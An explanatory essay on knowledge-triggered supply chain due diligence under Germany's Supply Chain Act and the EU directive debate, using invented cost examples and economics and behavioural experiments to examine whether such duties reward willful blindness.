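# Knowledge-triggered due diligence duties and the incentive toward willful blindness

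## What is a due diligence duty that begins with knowledge?

In supply chain law, due diligence is the work a company does to find out whether its business harms people or the environment, to prevent or end the harm it finds, and to account for what it did. For years this work was voluntary. The United Nations adopted its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011, and in 2016 the German government asked companies to follow them under a National Action Plan that carried no penalties. Surveys in 2020 found that only 13 to 17 percent of the companies questioned met the plan's requirements. The federal government (Bundesregierung) gave this result as its reason for a binding law in the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die unternehmerischen Sorgfaltspflichten in Lieferketten* (2021), the bill it sent to parliament that April.

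Klein (2023), in *Social Sustainability in Global Value Chains*, traces the German debate about supply chains to two disasters in garment factories whose customers included German discounters and fashion brands. The fire at Ali Enterprises in Pakistan killed 258 workers, and the collapse of Rana Plaza in Bangladesh in April 2013 killed 1,136. The brands owned neither factory, so any law written in response had to settle how far along its supply chain a company must look and what obliges it to start looking. One way to settle the starting point is a knowledge trigger, under which a duty begins only when the company has information about a problem or the law treats it as having that information.

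### A supermarket, a packing house and a farm

A supermarket chain that sells boxed tomatoes might buy them from a packing house, which washes, sorts and boxes them. The packing house buys the tomatoes from a farm. This sequence is the supply chain, and each step back from the supermarket is a tier. The packing house is a direct supplier, or tier 1, because it has a contract with the supermarket. The farm has no contract with the supermarket, so it is an indirect supplier, as is the firm that sells the farm its fertiliser.

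Suppliers of services count as well as suppliers of goods. Markant's *Guide regarding the impact of the LkSG in retail* (the German abbreviation for the Supply Chain Act) gives a similar example with chocolate biscuits. The biscuit maker may be the supermarket's direct supplier, while the cocoa farmer, the haulier and the transport insurer behind it are all indirect suppliers.

In German law, the contract alone decides a supplier's tier. Suppose the farm's lorries skip the packing house and unload at the supermarket's own warehouse. The farm remains an indirect supplier because the contracts have not changed, according to the *FAQ on the Supply Chain Act* (2025) on the government information site CSR in Deutschland. A company could exploit this rule by placing a middleman between itself and an awkward supplier. To prevent this, the law treats an indirect supplier as a direct one if the company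 arranged the supplier relationship improperly or made a deal to escape its duties. This exception does not apply to a supermarket that has always bought through packing houses for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Searching by the calendar, or on notice

Now suppose that the farm withholds wages from its seasonal pickers, and that nobody at the supermarket has heard about it.

Under a standing duty to search, the supermarket must ask, at set intervals, who grows its tomatoes, where, and under what conditions. It breaks the law if it fails to ask, whether or not anything is wrong at the farm. Under a knowledge trigger, it owes the pickers nothing until it receives a complaint, a newspaper report or a letter from a union. From then on, it must investigate and respond.

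Under a standing duty, the company must look for harm at its own expense, whereas under a knowledge-triggered duty, someone else must first discover the harm and tell the company. That person may be a picker who is owed three months' pay and has never heard of the supermarket.

Few statutes are purely one or the other. Germany's Supply Chain Act, formally the Bundestag's *Act on Corporate Due Diligence Obligations in Supply Chains* (2021), uses both and divides them by tier. Initiative Lieferkettengesetz, a coalition of campaign groups, explains in *Was das neue Gesetz liefert* that companies must analyse risks systematically in their own business and at direct suppliers, and as occasion demands at indirect ones.

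### How the German Act divides the chain

The Act has applied since January 2023 to companies with at least 3,000 employees in Germany, and since January 2024 to those with at least 1,000. Once a year, each company must analyse the risks to human rights and the environment in its own business and at its direct suppliers, then weigh and prioritise them. The supermarket must therefore analyse the risks at its shops, its warehouses and the packing house.

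If the analysis turns up a risk at the packing house, the supermarket must take preventive measures without undue delay. It must consider human rights when it chooses suppliers, obtain contractual assurances, provide training and agree on ways to check compliance. If a violation has already occurred or is imminent, the supermarket must act to end or reduce it. If it cannot do so in the foreseeable future, it needs a written plan with a timetable. The Act requires the supermarket to end the relationship only if the violation is very serious and the plan and every milder means have failed.

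The main provision for the farm is section 9, which requires the supermarket to act when it has what the Act calls "substantiated knowledge", meaning actual indications that a violation at an indirect supplier may be possible. The supermarket must then carry out the kind of risk analysis that it has to do for the packing house even without such knowledge, take preventive measures towards whoever is responsible, draw up a plan to prevent, end or minimise the violation and, if necessary, revise its public policy statement.

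The term is misleading in both German and English because it seems to require proof. *Germany* (2021), a comment by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), rendered it as "proven knowledge" of violations, which is stricter than the statute. The supermarket's duty begins when it has some factual sign that the farm might be withholding wages, even if it does not know that the farm is. According to Jahn (2021), who commented on the bill while parliament was still considering it, the government's explanatory notes treated media reports as enough. Federal officials have since published guidance on what else counts.

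Three other provisions make the distinction between direct and indirect suppliers less strict. The most important requires a company to run an extra analysis whenever it has to expect a significantly changed or expanded risk situation in its supply chain, for instance because of a new product, project or field of business. CSR in Deutschland confirms that this analysis also covers indirect suppliers, as far as the obviously new or changed risks lie with them. So if the supermarket launches a range of berries from a country where it has never bought before, it must look at the berry farms without waiting for a complaint. The analysis doesn't extend to the old tomato farm, where nothing has changed.

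Every company under the Act must also run or join a complaints procedure that is open to reports about indirect suppliers. Complainants need not be victims themselves, so a union or a charity can file on the pickers' behalf. Klein considers the procedure particularly important for indirect suppliers because it is one way a company learns of violations there. It works only if people at the far end of the supply chain know that it exists and dare to use it. Finally, the assurances that the supermarket obtains from the packing house must include a promise to address the same expectations further along the chain, so some version of the duty reaches the farm by contract even when the statutory duty does not.

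The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) enforces these duties and can enter premises, demand documents and impose fines. Fines can reach 8 million euros or, for companies with an annual turnover above 400 million euros, 2 percent of global turnover. A company can be fined even if it was only negligent. Failing to carry out the yearly analysis of the packing house is an offence in itself, whereas for the farm the list of offences refers to the analysis required once the company has substantiated knowledge. Breaches of the Act create no new claim for damages in the civil courts.

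The Act is unlikely to keep this form for long. The Bundesregierung's October 2025 amendment bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes*, would keep the duties but no longer require companies to report on them. It would limit fines to failures to prevent or remedy harm, draw up the required plans, or set up a complaints procedure, so a company would not be fined for skipping its risk analysis altogether. Parliament scheduled its first debate on the bill for 16 January 2026 (Bundestag, *Plenum berät über Vorlagen zum Lieferkettengesetz*, 2026), and the government intends to replace the Act later with a law that implements the EU's due diligence directive. About 5,200 companies had to report under the German rules. The governing coalition's reform package of July 2026 would leave about 150 under a duty (van Rinsum, *Reformpaket der Koalition*, 2026).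 Enforcement may already be loosening. *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck*, an August 2026 investigation by the broadcaster ZDFheute, accuses the economics ministry of systematically weakening the agency's checks.

### Why lawmakers chose a trigger

There are serious reasons for drawing the line between packing house and farm, although businesses also lobbied for it.

One reason for a lighter duty towards distant firms is that a company has less influence over them. The supermarket can write conditions into the packing house's contract, send an inspector, or buy elsewhere next season. It has none of these powers directly over the farm, which may sell most of its crop to other people. A lighter duty is consistent with the Act's criteria for what a company can fairly be expected to do, which are its ability to influence whoever is responsible, the nature of its business, the severity and likelihood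 of the harm, and its own part in causing it.

Cost is another reason, and the one the government gave. Maihold, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Responsibility in Supply Chains*, report that the government confined the main duties to large companies and their immediate supply chains to avoid excessive bureaucracy and to place the burden on firms able to carry it. In its bill, the government estimated that business would pay about 43.5 million euros a year, including some 15 million for paperwork, plus roughly 110 million once at the start. Those estimates already assume the lighter regime for indirect suppliers. Analysing every tier each year would be a far bigger undertaking, because a packing house may buy from dozens of farms and a supermarket buys from a great many such firms.

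Much of that work would also fall on small firms that the law was meant to spare. The cheapest way for the supermarket to search every tier is to send the packing house a questionnaire and tell it to send copies to its farms. The Bundesregierung acknowledged in 2021 that small and medium-sized companies would feel indirect effects even though the bill placed no duty on them, and EU legislators have since worried about the same thing. Haufe's *Änderungen an der CSDDD durch das Omnibus-Paket* describes a December 2025 compromise on the directive under which large companies should ask partners with fewer than 5,000 employees only for information they cannot reasonably get another way. A trigger reduces such requests but does not stop them, because the supermarket still requires contractual promises from the packing house, which in turn requires them from the farm.

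The last reason is fairness. A farm that cheats its pickers will hide it, and it seems wrong to punish the supermarket for something nobody in its position could have seen. German lawmakers took this seriously throughout the Act. The bill describes a duty to make an effort, not to succeed or to guarantee that no harm occurs. Klein adds that no company has to do what is legally or factually impossible, and that the authority must judge a company's decisions by what was reasonable when it made them.

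Some of these reasons support a knowledge trigger better than others. A standing duty is already fair if it requires only effort, since a supermarket that searched sensibly and missed the withheld wages has broken no rule. A company's limited influence is a better reason to limit what it must fix than what it must find out. A supermarket that could never force the farm to pay its pickers can still learn which region its tomatoes come from and what inspectors have found there. Cost and the burden on small suppliers are stronger reasons, because both grow with every tier searched, regardless of what the search finds.

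The counterargument is that much of the harm occurs beyond direct suppliers. Maihold and colleagues give the example of metals, where most human rights violations in the supply chain happen at the mines. Germany imported basic metals worth 56.86 billion euros in 2019, but German firms rarely buy directly from a mine. FIDH made the same point about supply chains in general. Before parliament voted, campaigners asked for full duties towards indirect suppliers as well, the first change listed in the Initiative Lieferkettengesetz's *Rechtliche Stellungnahme zum RegE* (2021). If they are right about where violations cluster, the yearly analysis in the German law is most thorough where violations are least common.

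### What it means to know

Under a trigger, a great deal depends on the word "knowledge", and lawyers use it in more than one sense.

Actual knowledge is what a person or company in fact knows. The supermarket has actual knowledge once its tomato buyer reads a union's letter about the withheld wages.

Constructive knowledge is what a person or company should have known and the law therefore treats as known. If the letter lay unopened for months in an inbox that any competent buyer would have checked, a court or an authority may treat the buyer as having read it, even if the buyer was only careless and suspected nothing.

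Willful blindness means suspecting a fact and choosing not to confirm it. The buyer notices that the price of the tomatoes could hardly cover lawful wages, guesses why, and cancels a planned visit to the farm to avoid finding out.

Substantiated knowledge, the German trigger, does not exactly match any of these. It requires less than actual knowledge of a violation. Signs of a possible violation are enough, but they must exist and must in some sense have reached the company. A supermarket has considerable control over whether such signs reach it. It decides whether its buyers visit farms, whether the packing house has to name its growers, and how easily pickers can find the complaints line. If the supermarket owes the pickers nothing until signs of trouble reach it, the law may reward it for making sure they never do.

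## Why would such a duty reward not looking?

The worry that a company might benefit from avoiding signs of harm entered EU politics in 2025. In 2024 the EU had adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which required large companies to look for harm wherever in their chain of activities it was most likely and most severe. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the directive in its Omnibus I package. A company would still have to map the general areas where harm was likely among both its direct and indirect partners. It would then have to examine its direct partners in depth, but its indirect partners only if it had "plausible information" suggesting harm there.

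The UN human rights office published a commentary on the proposal that May (OHCHR, 2025). The office warned that the change could discourage companies from finding out how much risk they were involved in, according to *Omnibus could mar human rights due diligence, warns UN*, an article from ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants. A company without plausible information would have no duty to act, so it would have little reason to seek any. The office expected that, beyond the first tier, companies would respond to harm only after it had happened.

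OHCHR's commentary also argued that the proposal moved the work of finding harm from companies to trade unions and civil society organisations, and that protection would then depend on where a worker lived. Pickers in a region with a strong, independent union could expect someone to write to the supermarket, but pickers on an identical farm with no union or campaign group nearby could not. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, ENNHRI (2025), which represents more than 50 such bodies, repeated the point in November and said that the media and its own members would also have to do the monitoring.

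Both organisations could cite the Commission's own staff, who had written in a document accompanying the proposal that the main risks most often occur further up or down the chain than tier 1.

EU legislators did not adopt this part of the proposal. They kept a single risk-based approach for direct and indirect partners, as OECD Watch's *Cleaning up the damage to the CSDDD from the Omnibus* notes. The criticism still matters because section 9 of the German Act, which is in force, works in much the same way. If anything, the criticism fits the German Act better. Under the Commission's text, a supermarket would at least have had to know that tomato growing in a certain region carried a risk of wage theft, even if it never learned about one particular farm. The German Act requires no such regular survey beyond direct suppliers.

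When the UN office made its prediction, no company had yet worked under the rule. Whether the prediction is plausible depends on how the consequences of looking compare with those of not looking.

### The supermarket's sum

We can add invented figures to the example of the supermarket and the tomato farm. The farm has a 20 percent chance (p) of withholding wages. Finding out costs the supermarket €20,000 (c). If it finds abuse, it must put things right, which costs €500,000 (r). If it does not look, outsiders have a 10 percent chance (q) of exposing any abuse that exists. If they do, the supermarket must pay for the remedy and also loses €1 million in reputation (L).

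Looking: c + p·r = €20,000 + 0.2 × €500,000 = €120,000

Not looking: p·q·(r + L) = 0.2 × 0.1 × €1,500,000 = €30,000

These are averages over many such farms. A supermarket that looks at all of them pays €90,000 more per farm than one that looks at none.

Most of that difference comes from the bill that follows if the search finds a problem, not from the price of the search. Even if a charity inspected the farm for free, looking would cost the supermarket €100,000 on average, because one inspection in five would leave it with a €500,000 bill. Without the inspection, it faces that bill only if somebody else finds out, which happens in one case in fifty.

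Every term in the sum is simplified. The chance of abuse, p, is the supermarket's honest guess before anyone visits the farm. A search, at cost c, always gives the right answer, although real inspections miss things and sometimes raise false alarms. The remedy, r, costs the same whether the abuse is discovered early or late, and the supermarket always pays for it once it knows. The chance of exposure, q, does not depend on whether the supermarket has looked. The loss of reputation, L, occurs only if outsiders expose the abuse, not if the supermarket finds and fixes it first. Neither line includes a fine, because under a pure knowledge trigger a company that knows nothing has broken no duty, and the example assumes that a company that does know complies.

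The €500,000 figure for r is especially doubtful. The German Act requires effort, not success, so a supermarket might comply for much less. A law that requires less of companies once they know about a problem gives them less reason to avoid finding out, but it also does less for the pickers.

The supermarket's calculation includes harm to the pickers only through the cost of repaying them and the embarrassment of being caught not paying them. Suppose that hidden abuse costs the pickers €1 million in lost wages, debt and ill health. If the supermarket does not look, there is an 18 percent chance that abuse exists and stays hidden, so the pickers' average loss is €180,000. Adding the supermarket's own €30,000 brings the full cost of not looking to €210,000, against €120,000 for looking. Looking therefore costs less overall, but it costs more for the supermarket, which makes the choice. Because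 the German Act creates no new claim for damages, the pickers cannot use it to make the supermarket bear their loss.

### Information that comes with a bill

Free information does not normally make a decision-maker worse off, because they can ignore it and carry on as before. Under a knowledge-triggered duty, however, the supermarket cannot lawfully carry on as before once it knows about the withheld wages, so learning about them can leave it worse off even if the information is free.

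Economists worked on this problem long before supply chain laws existed. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied how liability rules affect a person's willingness to learn how dangerous an activity is. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) describes liability as the law that determines when the victim of an accident can recover losses from the person who caused it. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they took less care than they should have.

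An invented example shows why the difference matters. A factory owner has an old chemical tank with a 20 percent chance of being corroded. A corroded tank will leak and do €1 million of damage to the neighbours unless the owner repairs it for €300,000. An inspection costs €20,000.

Under strict liability, an owner who does nothing pays €200,000 on average. Repairing the tank without an inspection costs €300,000. Inspecting it and repairing it only if necessary costs €20,000 plus a fifth of €300,000, or €80,000 in all. The owner therefore inspects, which is also the cheapest course for the owner and the neighbours together. Shavell's general result is that strict liability gives injurers the right incentive to acquire information, because they bear all the harm that the information could prevent.

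Under negligence, the incentive to inspect depends on whether the court considers the decision not to inspect. Suppose the court asks only whether the owner acted sensibly given what the owner knew. An owner who never inspected the tank knew only of a 20 percent chance of a leak, and spending €300,000 on repairs to avoid an average loss of €200,000 would not have been sensible. That owner is not negligent and pays nothing, while the neighbours bear the loss. An owner who inspects can expect to spend €80,000, because a tank known to be corroded is clearly worth repairing. Now suppose the court also asks whether a sensible owner would have inspected. A sensible owner would have, since inspecting, and repairing if needed, costs €80,000 on average and avoids an average loss of €200,000. An owner who did not inspect is then liable for the leak, so owners no longer gain by staying ignorant.

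A knowledge trigger works like the court that considers only what the owner knew. In the negotiations over the EU directive, the member states' governments moved some way towards also counting what a company should have known. Their version, as ENNHRI describes it, would have required an in-depth look at an indirect partner if the company had objective and verifiable information or could reasonably be expected to know of it.

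Insurance complicates Shavell's result. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, found that when injurers can insure themselves, information may have a negative private value under strict liability as well as under negligence. Information can still reduce the expected cost of accidents, but it also exposes the injurer to what they call classification risk, the risk of being moved into a more expensive insurance class. An owner who pays an average premium for a tank of unknown condition could face a higher one after an inspection. So making a company pay for all the harm it causes, a much harsher rule than anything in the German Act, would not always be enough to make it look.

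### A disclosure rule that stops the tests

The closest parallel to a knowledge trigger comes from consumer protection. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) asked whether a seller who can test a product will test it and disclose the results. They found that the seller will fail to test and disclose only if the law requires disclosure. They called this result paradoxical, but what a buyer can infer from a seller's silence explains it.

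Suppose a garden chair is equally likely to be worth €60, €80 or €100 to a buyer, depending on how long it will last, and nobody can tell which by looking. Testing costs the seller €3 per chair.

With no disclosure rule, buyers might at first assume that a silent seller has not tested, and pay the average value of €80. A seller can exploit this by testing in secret. If the chair is worth €100, the seller publishes the result and charges €100. If it is worth less, the seller keeps quiet and still collects €80. This earns about €87 on average, and the gain of about €7 is well above the cost of the test. But buyers will come to suspect that silent sellers are hiding poor results, and will pay less for chairs without a published result. Sellers of €80 chairs then have to publish too, to distinguish their chairs from the worst ones, until a chair without a published result sells for only €60.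 A seller who tests and publishes now averages €77 after paying for the test, which is more than the €60 from staying silent.

Now suppose that, to inform buyers better, the law requires sellers to publish every test result they have, and that sellers obey. A seller who publishes nothing no longer arouses suspicion, because buyers can infer that the seller did not test. They pay the average €80 for an untested chair. Tested chairs also sell for €80 on average, but testing costs €3, so sellers stop testing and buyers know less than they did before the law.

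A duty to remedy whatever one finds creates the same incentive, because it burdens a company that gets a bad result but not one that never looks. If anything, the supermarket has less reason to look than the chair maker. A good test result lets the chair maker charge more, whereas a supermarket that finds a well-run farm usually sells its tomatoes at the same price as before. Shoppers also don't draw conclusions from silence, since few of them expect a supermarket to publish anything about the farms behind a packing house. So even without a duty to remedy, the tomato market largely lacks the pressure that made chair makers test without a disclosure rule.

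Matthews and Postlewaite ended with laws that make testing itself mandatory. In a supply chain, the equivalent is a standing duty to search.

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), by the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, examines a further difficulty with toxic products. The supermarket calculation assumed that the company was equally likely to be found out whether or not it looked. That assumption fails for a chemical whose effects appear after decades. Someone who falls ill will usually have to prove that the product caused the illness, and the strongest evidence would be a long-term study, which the manufacturer is best placed to carry out. If the manufacturer never commissions one, the evidence may never exist. A manufacturer that tests therefore learns of any harm but also makes it more likely that outsiders can prove it.

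Something similar can happen in a supply chain, though less severely. An employee can leak an inspector's report on the farm, or an authority can demand it. But withheld wages are easier to prove than the cause of a cancer that could have many causes, because the pickers know what they were promised and what they received even if the supermarket never sends an inspector.

### When looking is the cheaper choice

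The supermarket's calculation favored not looking because of the figures chosen. The table below changes those figures and keeps everything else the same.

| Change to the example | Looking | Not looking | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €120,000 | €30,000 | Not looking |
| The search is free | €100,000 | €30,000 | Not looking |
| Abuse is likelier (p = 0.5) | €270,000 | €75,000 | Not looking |
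| Exposure is likelier (q = 0.5) | €120,000 | €150,000 | Looking |
| The reputational loss is €6 million | €120,000 | €130,000 | Looking |
| The remedy costs €50,000 | €30,000 | €21,000 | Not looking |
| The remedy costs €50,000 and q = 0.2 | €30,000 | €42,000 | Looking |
| Knowing the farm is worth €100,000 to the business | €20,000 | €30,000 | Looking |

The third row is the most troubling because the supermarket saves more by not looking at farms it has more reason to suspect. With these figures, the saving rises from €90,000 to €195,000 per farm as abuse becomes more likely, because looking is then more likely to lead to a bill for the remedy, while exposure remains improbable. This incentive is limited, because a supermarket whose suspicion rests on facts about the particular farm may already have the actual indications that trigger its duty under section 9.

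Of these values, the chance of exposure, q, affects the result most. Looking becomes cheaper than not looking once q passes 40 percent. The 10 percent figure could be the chance of exposure in a single year, and a supermarket may buy from the same farm for many years. If the abuse continues and each year brings a fresh 10 percent chance, the chance that it comes out within five years is 41 percent, just enough to make looking worthwhile. A buyer who expects to change jobs soon may not consider the risk in later years.

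The chance of exposure also depends on whether workers are organized. Suppose q is 50 percent at a farm in a region with an active union and 2 percent at a farm in a region where nobody investigates. Not looking costs the supermarket an average of €150,000 at the first farm and €6,000 at the second. It will therefore inspect the first farm, where outsiders had an even chance of finding the abuse anyway, and skip the second, where the abuse is unlikely to come to light without its visit. OHCHR objected that pickers without a union would be less likely to trigger the company's duty. In this example, the company also has less reason to inspect their farms voluntarily.

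Reputation can also reverse the result, but if the other values stay the same, L has to exceed €5.5 million for a single farm. A famous brand might lose that much over one scandal, but a maker of industrial pumps unknown to consumers probably would not.

In the original example, a cheap remedy would make looking the less expensive choice only if exposure also became more likely. Even a free remedy would produce only a tie, at €20,000 each way, because the supermarket would still have to pay for the search. According to ICAEW's article, OHCHR warned that harm neglected early can escalate and increase a company's legal and financial risks. If the supermarket could settle the matter for €100,000 early or €500,000 late, looking would cost it €40,000, still more than the €30,000 for not looking. Doubling q to 20 percent would raise the cost of not looking to €60,000, making looking the less expensive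 choice.

The last row represents the argument that businesses tend to make. If a supermarket knows its farms, it may get warning of a failed harvest, find a better grower or win a customer who cares about its supply chain. In this example, looking would be worthwhile if these benefits exceeded €90,000 per farm. Peter van Veen, who directs corporate governance and stewardship at ICAEW, went further and called a clean supply chain a winning strategy with business customers and consumers. He also said that most companies that could come under the directive would already have mapped the risks in their chains. In OHCHR's *Türk urges EU to protect landmark legislation on business and human rights* (2025), Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, similarly noted that many businesses had already taken steps to comply.

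Those remarks are weaker evidence against the criticism than they seem. Companies that prepared for the directive were preparing for a duty to look past tier 1, so their preparations show little about what they would do without one. Better evidence comes from companies that objected to the Commission's proposal even though it would have required less of them. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Paper-pushers or change-makers* draws on the practice of members of the Nordic Business Network for Human Rights to argue that a focus on direct suppliers would create needless bureaucracy and parallel processes. ENNHRI explains that the parallel processes would arise because companies would still face expectations from investors, other stakeholders and laws outside the EU to look further along the chain. For such companies, the trigger in one statute is only a small influence on how far they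 look. But companies that join a human rights network are not a fair sample, and a law of this kind is mainly meant for companies that don't join one.

### Avoiding knowledge and not bothering to acquire it

A supermarket that never visits the farm may not be trying to avoid learning what happens there. Perhaps nobody at the company has thought about the farm, or the inspection budget has run out. Such neglect has different causes from deliberate evasion and calls for different remedies, though critics of knowledge triggers sometimes treat all ignorance as evasion.

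Setting the search cost to zero shows whether the supermarket is avoiding the knowledge itself or only the expense of searching. In the original example, it would still prefer not to know, so it is avoiding the knowledge. Now suppose the remedy costs only €10,000. Looking costs €22,000 on average and not looking costs €20,200, so the supermarket again doesn't look. But if the search were free, looking would cost only €2,000, and the supermarket would do it. It would like to know about the farm but doesn't think the knowledge is worth €20,000.

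Making searches easier therefore helps companies that neglect to look, but not those that avoid looking. A shared database of inspection reports would help the second supermarket, while the first would have a reason not to log in. Conversely, a rule that makes searching harder can keep a company ignorant even when it is willing to look. Under the Commission's proposal, a company mapping its chain could not have asked a partner with fewer than 500 employees for more information than a voluntary reporting standard covers, unless it had no other way to get it. The European Parliament's version also protected companies from penalties if they lacked the information needed to prevent or end a harm. ENNHRI warned that this safe harbour, combined with limits on what companies may ask, would create a significant loophole. A company could fail to learn about the farm because the law discouraged it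 from asking, and then escape a penalty because it did not know.

A trigger can also cause neglect through its effect on the budget. NOVA BHRE's *Omnibus I*, a critique from a business and human rights centre at a Lisbon university, argues that a legal duty focused on tier 1 would force companies to divert resources towards direct suppliers, although for most companies the worst harm occurs further away. If the supermarket has money for ten inspections and the law can punish it for missing one at a packing house, it will use all ten on packing houses. The farm then goes uninspected even if nobody fears what an inspector might find there, so much of what critics describe as an incentive not to look may be an incentive to inspect other sites.

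The pickers go unpaid whether the supermarket neglected to check the farm or deliberately avoided finding out. The difference can matter a great deal in law, because a supermarket that never thought about the farm is not willfully blind. The two kinds of company look the same from outside, since neither has visited. Offering them a free report on the farm would distinguish them, because a company that had merely neglected the farm would read it and one avoiding knowledge would not. Experimenters have put people in much the same position by offering them free information that might oblige them to act.

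## Do people and companies avoid knowledge that would oblige them to act?

When experimenters offer people free information about how their choice will affect someone else, about four in ten turn it down. Evidence about companies is scarcer. It is also harder to interpret, because a company that knows little about its suppliers may have tried to learn more and failed.

### A button that costs nothing to press

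The standard experiment comes from *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). One player, the decider, chooses between two options that determine how much money the decider and an anonymous recipient receive. In the basic version, the decider knows both players' payoffs under each option. Option A gives the decider $6 and the recipient $1, while option B gives each of them $5. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74 percent of deciders chose B, giving up $1 so that a stranger would get $4 more.

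In the second version, deciders still knew that A paid them $6 and B paid them $5, but not what the recipient would get. They knew only that one of two sets of payments applied, each with a 50 percent chance.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | Decider $6, recipient $1 | Decider $5, recipient $5 |
| Interests agree | Decider $6, recipient $5 | Decider $5, recipient $1 |

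Deciders could click a button to learn which row applied, at no charge. Even so, 44 percent did not click, and 86 percent of those chose A. Among the deciders who clicked and found that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, only 25 percent chose A.

Someone who cared only about how the money was divided would have clicked, because the information was free and showed which option was fair. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people in the basic version chose fairly mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. By not clicking, people could take the extra dollar without having to see themselves as unfair.

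Another, more charitable explanation from Spiekermann is that some people may believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. The payments lend this some support. For a decider who has not clicked, A and B both give the recipient $3 on average, so taking the extra dollar does no harm on average. The harm comes from the earlier decision not to click. The owner who never inspected the chemical tank was in a similar position.

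The original experiment was small. Its percentages are consistent with 32 deciders in the second version, 14 of whom did not click. The experiment also did not rule out more mundane explanations for not clicking. A click takes a little effort and delays the payment, and people tend to judge a harmful failure to act less harshly than an equally harmful act.

Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed most of these differences. They recruited 54 students at Emory University and replaced the button with two folders, only one of which revealed the recipient's payments. Every decider had to open one, so looking and not looking took the same time and effort. The students collected their money from envelopes, and not even the experimenters could tell who had chosen what.

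The result held again. Where interests conflicted, the share of deciders who made the fair choice fell from 78 percent when they could see everything to 22 percent when they could avoid looking. In the original experiment, it fell from 74 to 37 percent. Just over half of the students opened the folder that kept the payments hidden, and where interests conflicted, all of them took the extra dollar.

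Of the students who looked and found a conflict, 60 percent took the extra dollar anyway, compared with 25 percent in the original experiment, but the numbers were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Larson and Capra suggested that these students may have felt less guilty because the recipients could not be sure whether they had looked. Similarly, if outsiders cannot tell which farms a supermarket has inspected, it can learn about the withheld wages, do nothing, and later claim that it never knew.

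### How common is it, and who does it?

Researchers have since repeated the experiment many times. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 comparisons covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. It found that 40 percent of participants avoided information they could easily have obtained. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could stay ignorant than when the experimenter told them the consequences.

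That average covers a wide range. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) looked at 14 published studies that used this game and found that the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 percent. Overall, 1,492 of 3,332 people (45 percent) did not look. Other studies have found no such effect, including some with Norwegian participants and some on donations or relationships of trust. Small changes in the wording of the instructions can change the result a great deal. The 40 percent from these games is therefore not a basis for expecting the same share of supermarkets to avoid learning about their farms.

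Whether not looking did any harm also depends on what these people would have done with the information. They may have been selfish people who would have taken the extra dollar anyway and saw no point in clicking, in which case their ignorance harmed nobody. Or they may have been people who would have been fair if told the facts.

The people who avoid information seem to include both those who would have been less generous anyway and those who would have been more generous had they known. Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, written by members of the team behind the 2023 review, reports that people who chose to look were seven percentage points more likely to be generous than people who received the information without asking. This suggests that more generous people are more likely to look, but the gap is small. If it comes entirely from who chose to look, and 40 percent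 did not, then the people who stayed ignorant would have been only about 10 points less generous than average had they known. The overall fall in generosity was 15.6 points, concentrated in that 40 percent, so not knowing reduced their generosity by about 39 points. This rough calculation suggests that most of the lost generosity came from people who would have behaved differently had they known.

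*Deliberately Ignoring Unfairness* (Offer, Mischkowski and colleagues, 2024) found a different result in another game. Its 1,370 participants were each offered part of a sum of money by another player, and could accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. Someone offered $1 might not know whether the other player had $2 to share, which would make the offer fair, or $10. Finding out was free, but 53 percent chose not to. They rejected only 6 percent of the unfair offers, compared with 39 percent among those who looked. Together, the two groups rejected 21 percent, which was not significantly different from the rate among people who were told the sum outright. In this game, the option to stay ignorant mostly separated people who were willing to punish from people who were not, without changing how much punishment took place.

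How much a law could gain by making companies investigate depends partly on why they avoid knowing. A supermarket that would pay the pickers if it knew about them, but prefers not to know, would behave better once it received a report. One that intends to do as little as possible would ignore the report unless an authority was ready to enforce the duty to act on it.

### When people look

Several of the influences that Grossman and Hua regard as well established match factors in the supermarket's calculation. People avoid information more when it costs more to get, when acting fairly costs them more, and when they are under time pressure.

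In the supermarket's calculation, a higher chance of abuse made not looking more attractive, but people in the experiments were more willing to stay ignorant when the selfish choice was unlikely to hurt anyone. If the supermarket's buyers react the same way, they will feel most guilty about ignoring the farms where looking is likely to cost the company most. Because the calculation left out conscience, it may overstate how willing real people would be to ignore a farm they had strong reason to suspect.

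Whether people avoid information also depends heavily on what happens if they do nothing. Grossman and Hua describe a 2014 experiment by Grossman in which ignorance was most common when people had to act to get the information, less common when they had to choose one way or the other, and least common when they would see the information unless they declined it. A knowledge trigger resembles the first arrangement, since a supermarket that doesn't look into the tomato farm stays ignorant of it.

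Laziness could produce such an effect, but it would not by itself explain why participants readily overcame the same default when ignorance no longer gave them an excuse for a selfish choice, or why people in some experiments stayed ignorant even though it cost them money. Inattention still accounts for some of the ignorance, perhaps a sizable part according to Grossman and Hua, and the review team told Scientific American that it could not rule out that some people had failed to click by accident. The games therefore involve both neglect and avoidance, which are hard to tell apart in a supermarket.

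*The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance* (2019) describes several experiments in which small payments cut ignorance by more than 30 percentage points. Messages about social norms had no significant effect, and people who avoided information in one moral situation tended to avoid it in others. Vu, writing for a general audience, argues that moralising may even backfire, because people who feel that their self-image is under threat have more reason to avoid information. That idea still needs systematic testing, but if it is right, campaigns that shame companies over distant suppliers could lead some of them to investigate those suppliers less.

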